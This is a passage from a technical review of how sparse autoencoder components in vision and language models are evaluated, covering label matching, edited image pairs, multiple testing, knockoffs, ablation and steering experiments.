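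Groups matched the labels better than single components for every kind of SAE. The scores also depended on how the components were chosen. For the Matryoshka SAEs on COCO, taking the ten components with the highest individual F1 gave adjusted scores of 0.08 with 256 components and 0.16 with 2,048, while the greedy search gave 0.34 and 0.40.

When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 components per group in one CUB dictionary, half of the attributes needed no more than five, and very few needed more than ten. They doubt that a dictionary has properly learned an attribute that needs so many. Even a perfect match by a group of three shows only that the concept is spread across several components, so someone who wants to inspect or remove a single sunglasses component won't find one.

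A larger dictionary has more chances of a lucky match. To measure this, Klotz and colleagues matched an untrained SAE with random weights to the same labels. Its score rose steadily between 128 and 4,096 components. They subtracted this score from the trained dictionary's score to get the adjusted scores above. This makes dictionaries of different sizes easier to compare, but it corrects only the average over all labels and can't identify which matches are due to luck.

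### Pairs of images that differ in one attribute

A component can match a label because it responds to something that often accompanies the labelled concept. In a TopK dictionary with 2,048 components, the four top images for the component that best matched the COCO label "sports ball" were all related to tennis. Two clearly showed a ball, but another had no visible ball and was not labelled as containing one. A component for tennis would match the "sports ball" label fairly well, since tennis photographs often contain balls.

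*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* found the same problem in language models, where components that seem to represent reasoning can instead respond to simpler cues that occur alongside it.

To separate a concept from the things that usually appear with it, one can change only the concept in an image. Klotz and colleagues did this with Flux2, an image-editing model, to build two sets of paired photographs.

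For *synCUB*, Flux2 received a photograph of a bird and a second photograph showing the desired attribute, and changed only that attribute, for example from a solid to a spotted breast. The set covers 43 attributes. For *synCOCO*, Flux2 removed every object of one kind, such as umbrellas or cars. Klotz and colleagues did not add objects, because a car in place of a table would rarely look plausible.

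They checked the edits with an image classifier trained on the original labels, and reviewed flagged pairs by hand. The amount of checking differed between the two sets:

| | synCUB | synCOCO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Share flagged by the classifier | 54% | 72% |
| Human review | Flagged pairs only | Every pair that was kept |
| Pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |

The human review was needed, since reviewers rejected 36% of the synCOCO pairs that had passed the classifier, mostly because part of the object was still there. In synCUB, pairs that passed the classifier were kept without review. The researchers later checked a sample of these along with flagged pairs, without knowing which were which. They rejected 10.7% of the passed pairs and 20.7% of the flagged pairs, although the original review had removed only about 8% of the flagged pairs. At least a tenth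 of synCUB may therefore be faulty, which probably lowers the scores of good dictionaries, because a component can't respond to a change that is missing from the image.

### The perturbation score

The pairs test the groups found by matching. A group counts as active if at least one of its components is active. Its response to an edit is 1 if it switches on, −1 if it switches off, and 0 if it stays the same. The *perturbation score*, which Klotz and colleagues call TAPAScore, is

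score = Δadd − Δrem

where Δadd is the average response of the groups for the added attributes and Δrem is the average response of the groups for the removed ones.

For example, suppose we edit 100 images to change a bird's breast from solid to striped. The "striped" group is active on 10 of the originals and 60 of the edited images, so Δadd is 0.5. The "solid" group is active on 80 of the originals and 30 of the edited images, so Δrem is −0.5. The score is Δadd − Δrem = 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.

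A perfect dictionary would score 2 on synCUB but only 1 on synCOCO, where there are no additions and Δadd is set to 0. Scores from the two sets are therefore not comparable. The score also depends only on whether a group is active, so a code that falls from 5 to 0.1 after an edit counts as no change.

A group could get a good score by switching on or off after every edit, so Klotz and colleagues also checked the groups for attributes that an edit had not changed. These groups switched on or off in 12% of cases in synCOCO and 21% in synCUB. The researchers consider these rates low, but 21% is substantial. Faulty edits may account for some of the unwanted changes.

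### Where the two scores disagree

With CLIP embeddings, the best dictionary size depended on which score one used. The table describes results for groups of up to three components, with the untrained dictionary's score subtracted from the matching score:

| SAE | Matching on CUB | Perturbation on synCUB | Perturbation on synCOCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | Rises up to 2,048 components | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls beyond about 1,024 |
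| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 | Follows matching | Falls beyond about 1,024 |
| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256 | Follows matching | Peaks at 2,048, but lower overall |
| JumpReLU | Dips at 256, then rises up to 4,096 | Roughly stable | Falls only at 4,096 |

The two tests disagree most clearly for TopK SAEs on birds, where larger dictionaries contained components that matched the labels better but responded less to the attributes themselves. On COCO, label matching improved with dictionary size for all four kinds of SAE before levelling off, while perturbation scores fell for three of them.

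Klotz and colleagues conclude that the two scores largely agree, which fits the bird data but not COCO. On the bird data, dictionaries with higher matching scores also tended to have higher perturbation scores. On COCO, the correlation was near zero for groups and negative for single components, so the matching score was a poor guide to how a dictionary would respond to edits.

The decline with dictionary size was also weaker for DINOv2. On synCUB, its TopK dictionaries declined less, and its Matryoshka dictionaries did best at the largest sizes. The moderate sizes that Klotz and colleagues recommend may therefore not suit every model.

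It may also reflect the amount of training data. CUB has only about 6,000 training photographs, which is very few for learning 4,096 atoms. The BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed new bird photographs less accurately as they grew, a sign of overfitting. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because reconstruction on COCO kept improving while the perturbation scores fell. Still, a dictionary that is too large for 6,000 photographs may be fine for a million.

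Too many active codes also lowered scores. In TopK dictionaries with 1,024 components, matching on CUB was best with 16 or 32 active codes and dropped sharply beyond that. Perturbation scores were highest with 16 active codes on synCUB (using the best matching rule) and with 32 on synCOCO.

### Recognising a trained dictionary

A measure of interpretability should at least give a trained dictionary a better score than an untrained one. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations, using CLIP embeddings. They left the matching score unadjusted for this comparison.

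| Measure | What it measures | Separates trained from untrained? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching score | Agreement with labels | Yes, on both datasets |
| Perturbation score | Response to edits | Yes, with untrained and random near zero |
| Monosemanticity Score | Similarity of a component's images | Hardly, on either dataset |
| FMS | How well a trained predictor can relate components to attributes | On COCO but not on CUB |
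| CKNNA | Whether images keep the same neighbours | No, the untrained SAE scored higher |

The CKNNA result makes sense because random projections tend to preserve distances, so an untrained SAE can keep an image's neighbours without having learned anything. The Monosemanticity Score result is harder to interpret because Klotz and colleagues averaged the score over all components, although it was designed for judging single ones. A dictionary could contain many excellent components and still have an ordinary average.

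### The gap to a supervised probe

A low matching score could mean that the embeddings lack the concept or that the dictionary failed to isolate it. A *linear probe* helps distinguish these cases. This classifier uses the labels to find the best weighted sum of all the numbers in an embedding. Klotz and colleagues trained one for each label, and all their SAEs scored well below the probes on both datasets. The embeddings therefore contained information about the labels that no small group of components captured.

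Standard and Spatial-SAEs also fell well short of a linear classifier on ADE20K. Some gap is expected, because the classifier learns from the labels and the SAEs never see them. The classifier can also use anything that accompanies a label, such as a beach in photos labeled "sunglasses", so missed concepts don't explain the whole gap.

A *k-sparse probe* is a linear classifier that may use only k components, so it sits between a single component and a full probe. If a sunglasses probe does well with one component, the dictionary has isolated the concept, but if it needs fifty, the information is spread across them. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) uses k-sparse probes on a model of particle-detector data to see how many components each physical concept needs. It chooses the components on one set of events and scores the probe on another.

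### Searching thousands of components

If a researcher tests each of a dictionary's 4,096 components against a sunglasses label at a 1% false-positive rate, about 41 will pass by chance even if none has anything to do with sunglasses. Testing them against all 312 bird attributes would take 1.28 million tests and produce about 12,800 false matches.

Reporting F1 instead of a significance test does not avoid this problem. Suppose 5 of 500 photographs have a label, and each of 4,096 components is active on 5 photographs at random. On average, about three components will be active on two of the labelled photographs, which gives each an F1 of 0.4. If the researcher reports only the best match, that score looks like a partial success.

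The simplest remedy, as with names, is to choose the component on one set of labelled images and score it on another. If the 41 lucky components are retested on the second set at the 1% level, on average only 0.4 of them will pass again. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) applies the same principle to language models, using 60% of the data to train the SAE, 20% to assign a concept to each component, and the last 20% to test the component's effect on the model.

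Testing on new data from the same source doesn't remove confounding. If people in sunglasses are usually outdoors, a component for bright daylight will match the sunglasses label in every new sample. A better test for this problem compares photographs that are otherwise alike, such as people with and without sunglasses in equally bright light. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* uses both a similar matching step and held-out events. When suitable photographs are hard to find, pairs of edited images serve the same purpose.

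Another remedy is a stricter threshold, such as the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false match among 4,096 components below 1%, each component would have to pass at 0.00024%. This works well against chance matches, but a component can also pass because it has a weak, real relation to a label that is not its main concept. If its average code differs by a tenth of a standard deviation between photographs with and without sunglasses, it will pass half the time with about 4,400 photographs of each kind.

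Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello proved that, with enough data, every component with even a slight relation of this kind will pass, with or without the correction. They simulated experiments in which a treatment changed how common eyeglasses and hats were, then looked for components whose codes differed between treated and untreated faces. When the treatment had no effect, the corrected tests found almost nothing. When it had an effect, the corrected tests returned more and more components that mainly represented something other than eyeglasses or hats as the sample grew.

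Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello propose a stepwise search instead. It selects the component with the largest significant difference, groups the images by that component's code, and tests the remaining components within each group. A component that differed only because of its relation to the first should no longer show a significant difference. The search repeats these steps until no remaining component differs significantly. In the simulations, it usually found the components for both eyeglasses and hats, and it returned far fewer irrelevant ones than the standard tests. The proof that it works assumes that each affected concept has one component that represents it best, so the search could still go wrong when a concept is badly split across components.

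### Knockoffs

*Knockoffs* limit the share of false matches among all the components that a search selects. This share is the *false discovery rate*. The method gives each component a synthetic copy, which has the same correlations with the other components but was generated without looking at the labels. It then lets originals and copies compete to predict the label:

1. Fit a classifier that can use all the components and all the copies.
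2. For each component, subtract the size of the copy's weight from the size of the original's. Call the result W.
3. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + number of components with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is no more than the target rate.
4. Select the components with W ≥ t.

A component that adds nothing to the prediction is equally likely to score above or below its copy, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many strongly positive values arose by chance.

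Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this method to an SAE with 32,768 components for Pythia-70M, a small language model. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 components with the highest average activity and set the target rate at 10%. The method selected 129 of them, with a threshold of 0.158. By the rule above, at most 11 components could have had a W of −0.158 or lower, since (1 + 11)/129 is 9.3% and a twelfth would raise the ratio above 10%.

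Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 components carry information about sentiment and that the rest do not, but the second claim doesn't follow. Knockoffs limit false matches but not missed ones, and they test whether a component adds information beyond all the others. If two components carry the same information, the classifier may use only one, and the other will look irrelevant. Enkhbayar also interprets strongly negative values of W as signs of misleading components, but some negative values are expected by chance.

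The guarantee depends on the copies being realistic. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), but the codes of a sparse dictionary are mostly zero. The study also used one layer of one model and one random seed, and reported accuracy only on the training sentences. It kept only the most active components, which left out 98% of the dictionary, including most of the rare and specific components that people usually hope to find.

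The method also works poorly for concepts that involve only a few components. The numerator in step 3 is at least 1, so with a target of 10% the method selects either at least ten components or none. Sentiment can involve dozens of components, but "wears sunglasses" may involve only one or two, which this version of knockoffs could then never find.

This may explain a result in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*. Khera tested 89 components of GPT-2 on a task in which the model has to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. At a target of 5%, a method based on removing components found six that mattered, while Gaussian knockoffs found none. The rule above needs at least 20 components at that target. If Khera used the same rule, and only about six components were relevant, knockoffs had almost no chance of finding them.

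Even a well-controlled match is only an association. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) point out in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that controlling selection errors doesn't test how changing the component affects the model's output.

### When a component has no matching label

Most components can't match a label because there are too few labels. With 80 kinds of object and at most three components for each, no more than 240 of the 4,096 components can match, so at least 94% must remain unmatched however good the dictionary is. With the 312 bird attributes, at least 77% remain unmatched. Klotz and colleagues suggest that some unmatched components represent backgrounds or simple visual properties, but they did not test this.

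Labels can also be missing from individual images. If 100 photographs show sunglasses but annotators marked only 60 of them, a component that is active on exactly the right 100 has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.75. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* derives the general result that randomly missing labels lower F1 and leave recall unchanged. (It uses "precision" for what is recall here, because it treats the label as predicting the component.)

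Klotz and colleagues found several causes of poor matches by looking at the top images for bird attributes:

- One group matched to a striped breast had top images that fitted the attribute, but the label was clearly wrong for one of them.
- The group matched to orange upperparts was active on orange birds, but several had the colour on their undersides. It appears to represent orange plumage anywhere on the bird.
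- None of the top images for purple underparts showed them. Very few birds in the collection have this attribute, so the SAE had little chance to learn it.

Only the last of these is clearly a failure of the dictionary. F1 alone doesn't distinguish between them, so it is worth looking at the images before rejecting a component or its name.

An unmatched component can also reveal something that nobody thought of labelling. Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello applied their stepwise search to 44 videos from an experiment in which biologists exposed some ants to a treatment. The search returned two of the SAE's 4,608 components. One predicted the biologists' labels for grooming better than any other component, though its F1 was only 0.398. The other matched no behaviour. Its top images showed that it responded to a colour mark in the background, which happened to be more common in one group because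 the experiment was so small. This component was useless for studying ants, but it detected a real difference between the groups that exposed a flaw in the experiment.

If a component has a plausible name but no label, annotators can supply labels. They see a random mixture of active and inactive images, without knowing which are which, and say whether each has the property in the name. For the component renamed "dark area over the eyes", they might label 200 of the 1,000 active photographs and 200 of the 49,000 inactive ones. If they answered yes for 170 of the active photographs and 3 of the inactive ones, about 850 active and 735 inactive photographs would have the property overall. Precision would be 85%, recall 54% and F1 0.66, compared with 0.26 for "sunglasses". But with only three positive answers among the inactive photographs, the true recall could be anywhere from about 30% to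 85%, so most of the labelling effort should go into inactive images.

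## Removing a component and measuring the effect

A component can match a label perfectly and still have no influence on what the model does. Researchers test for this influence with *ablation*, which means removing the component from the embedding, running the rest of the model and measuring how the output changes. Ablation changes only the embedding, whereas editing a photograph changes the model's input.

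### What exactly to remove

A component with atom d and code z contributes z·d to the embedding h. Ablation subtracts this contribution:

h′ = h − z·d

With patch embeddings, one removes the component from every patch, using that patch's own code. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) uses this definition for DINOv2 and SigLIP because it has no strength parameter to tune.

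Subtracting the component from the embedding keeps the part that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Setting the component's code to zero and giving the model the rebuilt embedding loses that part. Suppose an embedding's squared distance from the average is 100, the dictionary explains 80% of it, and the component has a code of 3. The reconstruction error then has a squared length of 20, while the component's contribution has a squared length of only 9. Most of the change in the embedding would come from the error, and one couldn't tell which of the two had altered the output.

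This error can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) studied LLaVA-Next, which answers questions about pictures by passing image embeddings to a language model. Replacing the embeddings at the image positions with an SAE's reconstructions lowered accuracy only slightly, but also replacing those at the text positions brought it close to chance.

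Studies that use reconstructions should therefore compare a reconstruction without the component to one that has it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for a language model. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) includes a similar baseline for an aircraft classifier.

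*Projection* is a more drastic edit, which removes everything along the atom's direction:

h′ = h − (h·d)·d

Projecting out an atom's direction also removes part of what other components contributed, because atoms overlap. In the earlier worked example, the embedding (1.1, 0.8) was the sum of 0.5·d₁ and 1·d₃. Ablating d₃ subtracts 1·d₃ and leaves (0.5, 0), which is the contribution of d₁. Projecting out d₃ subtracts 1.3·d₃, because the dot product of the embedding with d₃ is 1.3, and leaves (0.32, −0.24). Projection also changes the embeddings of images on which the component is inactive. It is better for erasing all linear traces of a direction, but it doesn't isolate one component.

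But ablation is only as accurate as the code. The one-pass encoder in that example gave d₃ a code of 1.3, and subtracting 1.3·d₃ gives the same result as the projection.

### The effect on a linear classifier

A linear classifier gives each class a score w·h + b, where w is the class's list of weights and b is an offset. After ablation the score is

w·(h − z·d) + b = (w·h + b) − z·(w·d)

so the score changes by −z·(w·d), the code times the dot product of the atom and the class weights.

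Suppose a sunglasses component has a code of 5, and its atom has a dot product of 0.8 with the weights for the class "sunglasses" and 0.05 with those for "guitar". For comparison, we can subtract a random vector of the same length. If embeddings have 768 dimensions and each class's weights have length 2, a random vector of length 1 typically has a dot product of about ±2/√768 ≈ ±0.07 with those weights.

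| Subtracted from the embedding | Change in "sunglasses" score | Change in "guitar" score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 times the atom | −4.0 | −0.25 |
| 5 times a random direction | About 0.36 up or down | About 0.36 up or down |

A large drop in one score may not change the prediction. Suppose "sunglasses" starts at 9 and "ski mask" at 6, and the atom's dot product with the "ski mask" weights is 0.5. Ablation lowers the scores to 5 and 3.5. The model still predicts "sunglasses", but its lead shrinks from 3 to 1.5, so it helps to report both the change in the lead and the number of predictions that flip.

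We can calculate the effect on every class from the class weights, the atom and the codes without an experiment, so the drop of 4.0 only shows that the atom and the "sunglasses" weights point in similar directions. The evidence for the component's name comes from *selectivity*, meaning that the effect is large where the name predicts one and small elsewhere. If 300 of 1,000 classes lost almost as much as "sunglasses", the component would not be specific to sunglasses. The effect should also appear on held-out photographs of sunglasses and not on other photographs. We can't check this from the weights alone, because it depends on the codes.

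Removing a random direction is a weak control. In 768 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to every class's weights, whereas a learned atom lies along a direction in which the embeddings vary, so removing almost any component will have a larger effect. Comparing the component with others that have similar codes is a harder test. Passing it still doesn't show that the dictionary learned its atoms well, since *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a dictionary with frozen random atoms kept much of its score on a causal editing test.

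If nonlinear layers follow the edit, the formula no longer gives the effect, and one has to run the model to measure it. Most of the experiments below require this.

### Predictions that change in the right way

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) looked at what the model predicts instead when a component is removed. They trained an SAE with 24,576 components on CLIP patch embeddings from layer 11 of 12, and a linear classifier for 200 bird species on CLIP's final output. To edit an image, they encoded its patch embeddings, recorded the reconstruction error, changed one code, decoded, and added the error back. Setting the code to zero is the same as subtracting z·d from the embedding, where z is the code's original value and d is the component's decoder direction.

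| Original prediction | Component they suppressed | New prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker |
| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird |
| Canada warbler | Black necklace | Wilson's warbler |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow |

In each case, the new species resembles the old one but lacks the named feature. This is better evidence than a drop in the blue jay score, because removing a component for blue jay heads could also lower that score but would be less likely to change the result to a similar bird without blue feathers.

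They also edited DINOv2 embeddings and used a linear classifier to label each patch of a scene. Suppressing a "sand" component in all patches changed the labels of sandy areas to "earth, ground" and "water", with little change elsewhere. In another scene, suppressing a "car" component removed the labels for the cars and also for a van, which suggests that "vehicle" may be a better name for the component.

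Stevens and colleagues conclude that their components are functionally independent and have causal effects. Their examples support the claim of causal effects for the components shown, but are weak evidence of independence, because the researchers found the components by browsing and did not report how often an edit failed, how much other classes changed on average, or what happened when they suppressed a random component.

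### An effect does not confirm a name

*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a changed class prediction doesn't identify the visual property behind it. Sharma, for example, described one component of an aircraft classifier as mostly rear landing gear, but all of its top images showed Boeing 737s, and some showed the area around the engine. If removing the component lowered the score for the 737, the result would fit "landing gear", "engine area" and "Boeing 737" equally well. To distinguish between these descriptions, one would have to compare the effect on 737s with their landing gear down and up, or look for an effect on other aircraft with similar gear.

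Sharma chose eight components that were easy to interpret and tested each on the 50 test patches where it was most active, so the results may not hold for weaker activations. Sharma compared removing a component only at its strongest position with removing it at all 49 positions of the image. The classifier averages the positions before it scores the classes, so removing a component at one position shifts the average by only 1/49 of z·d and could have little effect even if the classifier relies on that component. Sharma concluded that the evidence for a class is often spread over several positions and several components.

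Gu and colleagues turn the edited embeddings back into images to show the effect of the edit. They multiply a component's code by a factor γ and keep the reconstruction error, so the embedding changes by (γ − 1)·z·d. A factor of 0 ablates the component, and a factor above 1 strengthens it. They edit only the patches that account for at least 80% of the component's activation. For one bird component, the images that activated it most were consistent with pale tail feathers, the pose of the tail or a bird in flight. Strengthening the component made the tail whiter and left the rest of the bird much the same, which suggests that it represents the feathers.

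They then tested whether such pictures help predict codes on held-out photographs. GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that can process images, had to choose which of two similar photographs activated a component more strongly, so random guessing would score 50%. The table gives its accuracy for DINOv3 components.

| Evidence about the component | North American birds | Cars | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
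| Text description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top and low-activation images | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| The same, plus edited reconstructions | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The reconstructions raised accuracy in seven of eight combinations of dataset and image model, but by less than two points each time. Adding images with low codes helped much more, and it needs no decoder.

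The decoded pictures are also not fully reliable. When Gu and colleagues passed them back through the image model, the component's code had moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. A picture in which the tail turns white may therefore reflect how the decoder handles an unusual embedding.

### Removing blondness from CLIP

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) used labels, held-out images and random controls in one experiment. CLIP can classify the gender of CelebA faces without extra training, but hair colour affects its accuracy. Using the training images, they selected all components whose average code was higher for blond faces than for other faces by some margin. They chose the margin using validation images, set the selected codes to zero, and measured accuracy on a separate test set. The "worst group" is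 the combination of gender and hair colour on which CLIP made the most errors.

| What they removed | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 92.78% | 77.78% |
| Blondness components, strict rule | 93.61% | 81.11% |
| Blondness components, relaxed rule | 94.72% | 86.67% |
| Random components, relaxed rule | 92.92% | 78.89% |
| Neurons chosen by the relaxed rule | 93.47% | 80.56% |

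The strict rule required the margin that was best for both accuracies, while the relaxed rule favoured the worst group and allowed a loss of up to 4% in the other groups. Each row shows the setting that did best in the worst group, chosen from twelve layers and up to five dictionaries. Picking the best of so many results exaggerates the benefit, but the results for random components were picked from the same number and never improved on 77.78% under the strict rule.

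The percentages are consistent with a test set of 720 faces, 180 of them in the worst group. If those were the sizes, the strict rule corrected a net six faces, all in the worst group, while the relaxed rule corrected 16 in the worst group but added two errors elsewhere. The effect was therefore quite selective, although six faces is a small number.

This is good evidence that CLIP used the components to predict gender, but weaker evidence that all the components represent blond hair. Most blond people in CelebA are women, so the selection rule could also pick up components for long hair or make-up. The components' top images did show blond people, which helps but doesn't rule out these alternatives.

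Joseph and colleagues repeated the experiment on CLIP's ability to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, using images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Removing background components under the strict rule raised accuracy in the worst group from 22.43% to 24.61% at best, and helped in only five of twelve layers. Under the relaxed rule, accuracy in that group reached 36.6%. Joseph and colleagues suggest that a diffuse property such as a background becomes entangled with other properties earlier in the network than a local one such as hair.

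A third experiment removed components that respond to writing. CLIP often misclassifies a photograph if someone writes the name of another object on it. Setting 495 of 49,152 components to zero raised accuracy on three sets of such photographs from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by only 0.7 percentage points. So the group is fairly selective, but the experiment can't show what any one of the 495 components does.

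### When nothing happens

A model may still use a concept even if removing one of its components doesn't change the prediction. Suppose "sunglasses" leads the next class by 3 points, and two components for different kinds of sunglasses each contribute 2 points to that lead. Removing either one leaves a lead of 1 point, so the prediction stays the same, but removing both puts "sunglasses" 1 point behind and changes the prediction. A test that removes one component at a time and counts changed predictions would record no effect for either.

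How much a single component matters also depends on the dictionary. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained a linear classifier to recognise actions from the codes, then set the most heavily weighted components to zero without retraining the classifier. With a standard SAE, removing the top 50 components lowered accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%, while removing 50 random ones left it almost unchanged at 19.2%. With an SAE trained to keep the same components active across neighbouring frames, removing only the top ten lowered accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%. A researcher who tested only ten components of the standard SAE could easily have concluded that none of them mattered.

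An edit can also be made at too late a layer to have an effect. Rajaram and colleagues set all the embeddings at LLaVA-Next's image positions to zero, one layer at a time. In early layers this ruined the model's descriptions, but after layer 12 it hardly affected their coherence, because the model had already moved the information to the text positions. Removing a sunglasses component from the image positions at layer 20 would therefore probably have no effect, even if the model later mentions the sunglasses.

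Before accepting a null result, researchers should simultaneously remove all components that match the concept, and check that a larger edit at the same place changes the output.

### Adding a component

The converse test, *steering*, adds a multiple of the atom, s·d, to an embedding or sets the component's code to a chosen value. It can test whether the component is enough to produce an effect in an image that lacks the concept. For a linear classifier, steering provides no new information, because each score changes by s·(w·d), which uses the same dot product as removal with the opposite sign. If there are nonlinear layers between the embedding and the output, removal and steering can give different results.

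Steering requires choosing a strength s, and a large s can push the embedding far from anything the model normally produces. Joseph and colleagues set one code at a time to 150 in all patches and recorded how CLIP's probabilities over 5,000 words changed. They chose 150 because higher values had no further effect. Their *steerability* score adds up the squared changes in probability. The score is close to 1 if all the probability moves to one word, and about 0.1 if it spreads evenly over ten words.

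By this measure, 1,322 of 12,000 components (11%) scored above 0.1, and about 100, including a "dragon" component, moved nearly all the probability to a single word. A high score doesn't guarantee a coherent concept, since a component that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would score 0.5. Coherent components can also score low. One promoted "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground", which make sense together, but it scored low because no single word on the list covered them.

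Joseph and colleagues also report that steering a quarter of the dictionary's components (over 12,000) reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while steering a quarter of the layer's 768 neurons (192) reached about 50. The average neuron therefore reached more words than the average component, and the dictionary's advantage comes from its size.

Rajaram and colleagues steered LLaVA-Next between 50 random pairs of ImageNet classes. For each pair, they computed a direction from the two class averages, as White did for smiles, and added it at every image position. When they steered a picture of hay bales towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, so the edit preserved the outdoor setting. Directions derived from the language model's text embeddings of the class names worked no better than random ones. A direction can therefore have a clear meaning in text but no corresponding effect on images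 in the same model.

About 20 SAE components together reproduced most of the effect of these class directions, which were not themselves components. "Pizza" may therefore correspond to a group of components rather than a single one. A single component can still be enough for a simpler property. When the researchers activated a water component throughout a picture of a cannon on dry land, the model described a moat.

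Some uses of steering don't rely on the components' names, so their results can't show whether the names are correct. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), for example, edits CLIP's whole-image embedding using its most active components, without labels or names. This improved classification on all three datasets tested with a large CLIP model, though by less than with a smaller one. The gains show that the components carry useful information.

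### Concepts and functions in a language model

Removing a component always moves the embedding along the same atom, but later layers can turn that movement into different changes in the output. Hoang and colleagues studied how much the effect varies in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, using three kinds of SAE with about 65,000 components each.

They first selected components that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to groups of words, and the model has to find the right label for a new list. On examples the model had answered correctly, removing nine selected TopK components together lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine control components with similar frequency and strength lowered it to 93.6%, averaged over 20 trials. Removing the selected components lowered accuracy more than removing the controls in all twelve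 combinations of task and SAE, although the smallest difference was only 95.7% against 98.3%.

The controls make this strong evidence that the model uses these groups. But the components seem to support an operation, such as looking up a label, rather than a particular word or topic. Only three of the 239 selected components changed the output in one consistent direction when removed. If the model has to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in the next, removing a component that helps with copying will lower a different word's score each time.

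Hoang and colleagues also examined components for facts, specifically those that help determine which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 with enough data, only 25 had one consistent direction of effect. Many others had no pattern that the method could classify, and the rest often spread their effects over several directions. A name such as "France" could therefore correctly describe when a component is active without predicting the effect of removing it.

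Nobody has yet shown how common this is in image models. When a linear classifier is applied directly to the embedding, the effect always has the same direction. If several layers follow the embedding, as in the experiments on CLIP and LLaVA-Next, it makes sense to check whether the effect is similar across images before averaging it.

### Large effects from broken cancellation

A large effect can also be a by-product of how the dictionary divides up the embedding. In many models, a few very large values cause most of the variation in the embeddings to lie along a single direction. A dictionary can represent this direction with one atom, or with several atoms whose components in other directions cancel.

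Suppose the embedding is 10·p, and q is a direction at right angles to p. The atoms (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2, each with a code of 7.07, rebuild the embedding exactly, because they contribute 5·p + 5·q and 5·p − 5·q. Ablating the first atom leaves 5·p − 5·q, which has a large negative amount of q, while the original embedding had none. Any later layer that depends on q will respond, so the atom will look important for a property that the image never had.

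*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows that this happens in language models. In the most affected models, components that jointly represent p dominated the ranking by ablation damage, although they made up about 1% of the dictionary. In GPT-2, removing one component raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 17%. On average, 47 of GPT-2's 50 most important components had no counterpart in a second training run. To find the cause, the researchers removed only the part of each top component at right angles to p, which left the reconstruction of p intact. This alone caused 88–100% of the average damage in the four models tested, as expected if the damage comes from broken cancellation.

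The simplest remedy is to leave components that overlap with p out of the ranking. In GPT-2, this reduced the average damage from the top 50, measured as the increase in the model's loss, from 0.097 to 0.013. The remaining components were also more useful for targeted edits. In Pythia-1.4B, another language model, the researchers chose five of the top 50 to switch a sentence between "is" and "are". This never worked with the original ranking, but it worked 31.9% of the time with the corrected one. One can also subtract the p part before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction.

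Image dictionaries may have the same problem. In DINOv2, a single direction accounts for 96.2% of the variance in patch embeddings at the layer tested. An SAE left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but it left 34.3% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. The study did not rank DINOv2's components by ablation damage, so we don't know whether broken cancellation affects them too. A component's overlap with the dominant direction is easy to calculate and worth checking before treating a large ablation effect as evidence for a concept.

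## Comparison with random dictionaries and with single neurons

To find out how much of a dictionary's score comes from learning, researchers give the same test to a dictionary that learned less or nothing. If a trained dictionary has a naming score of 0.90 and one with random atoms scores 0.88, the 0.90 is not strong evidence that the trained dictionary has found concepts.

### Synthetic embeddings with known atoms

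In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues first tested whether SAEs recover the true atoms in synthetic data. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the atoms and built each embedding from about 20 of them. In one version, all atoms were equally common. In the other, the most common atom appeared in about one embedding in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000, which is closer to the long tail of concepts in real models. Every SAE had 3,200 components and an average of 20 active codes, matching the number of atoms in the data and the average number in each embedding.

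The table shows how many true atoms had a close match in the dictionary, meaning a learned atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

| SAE | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
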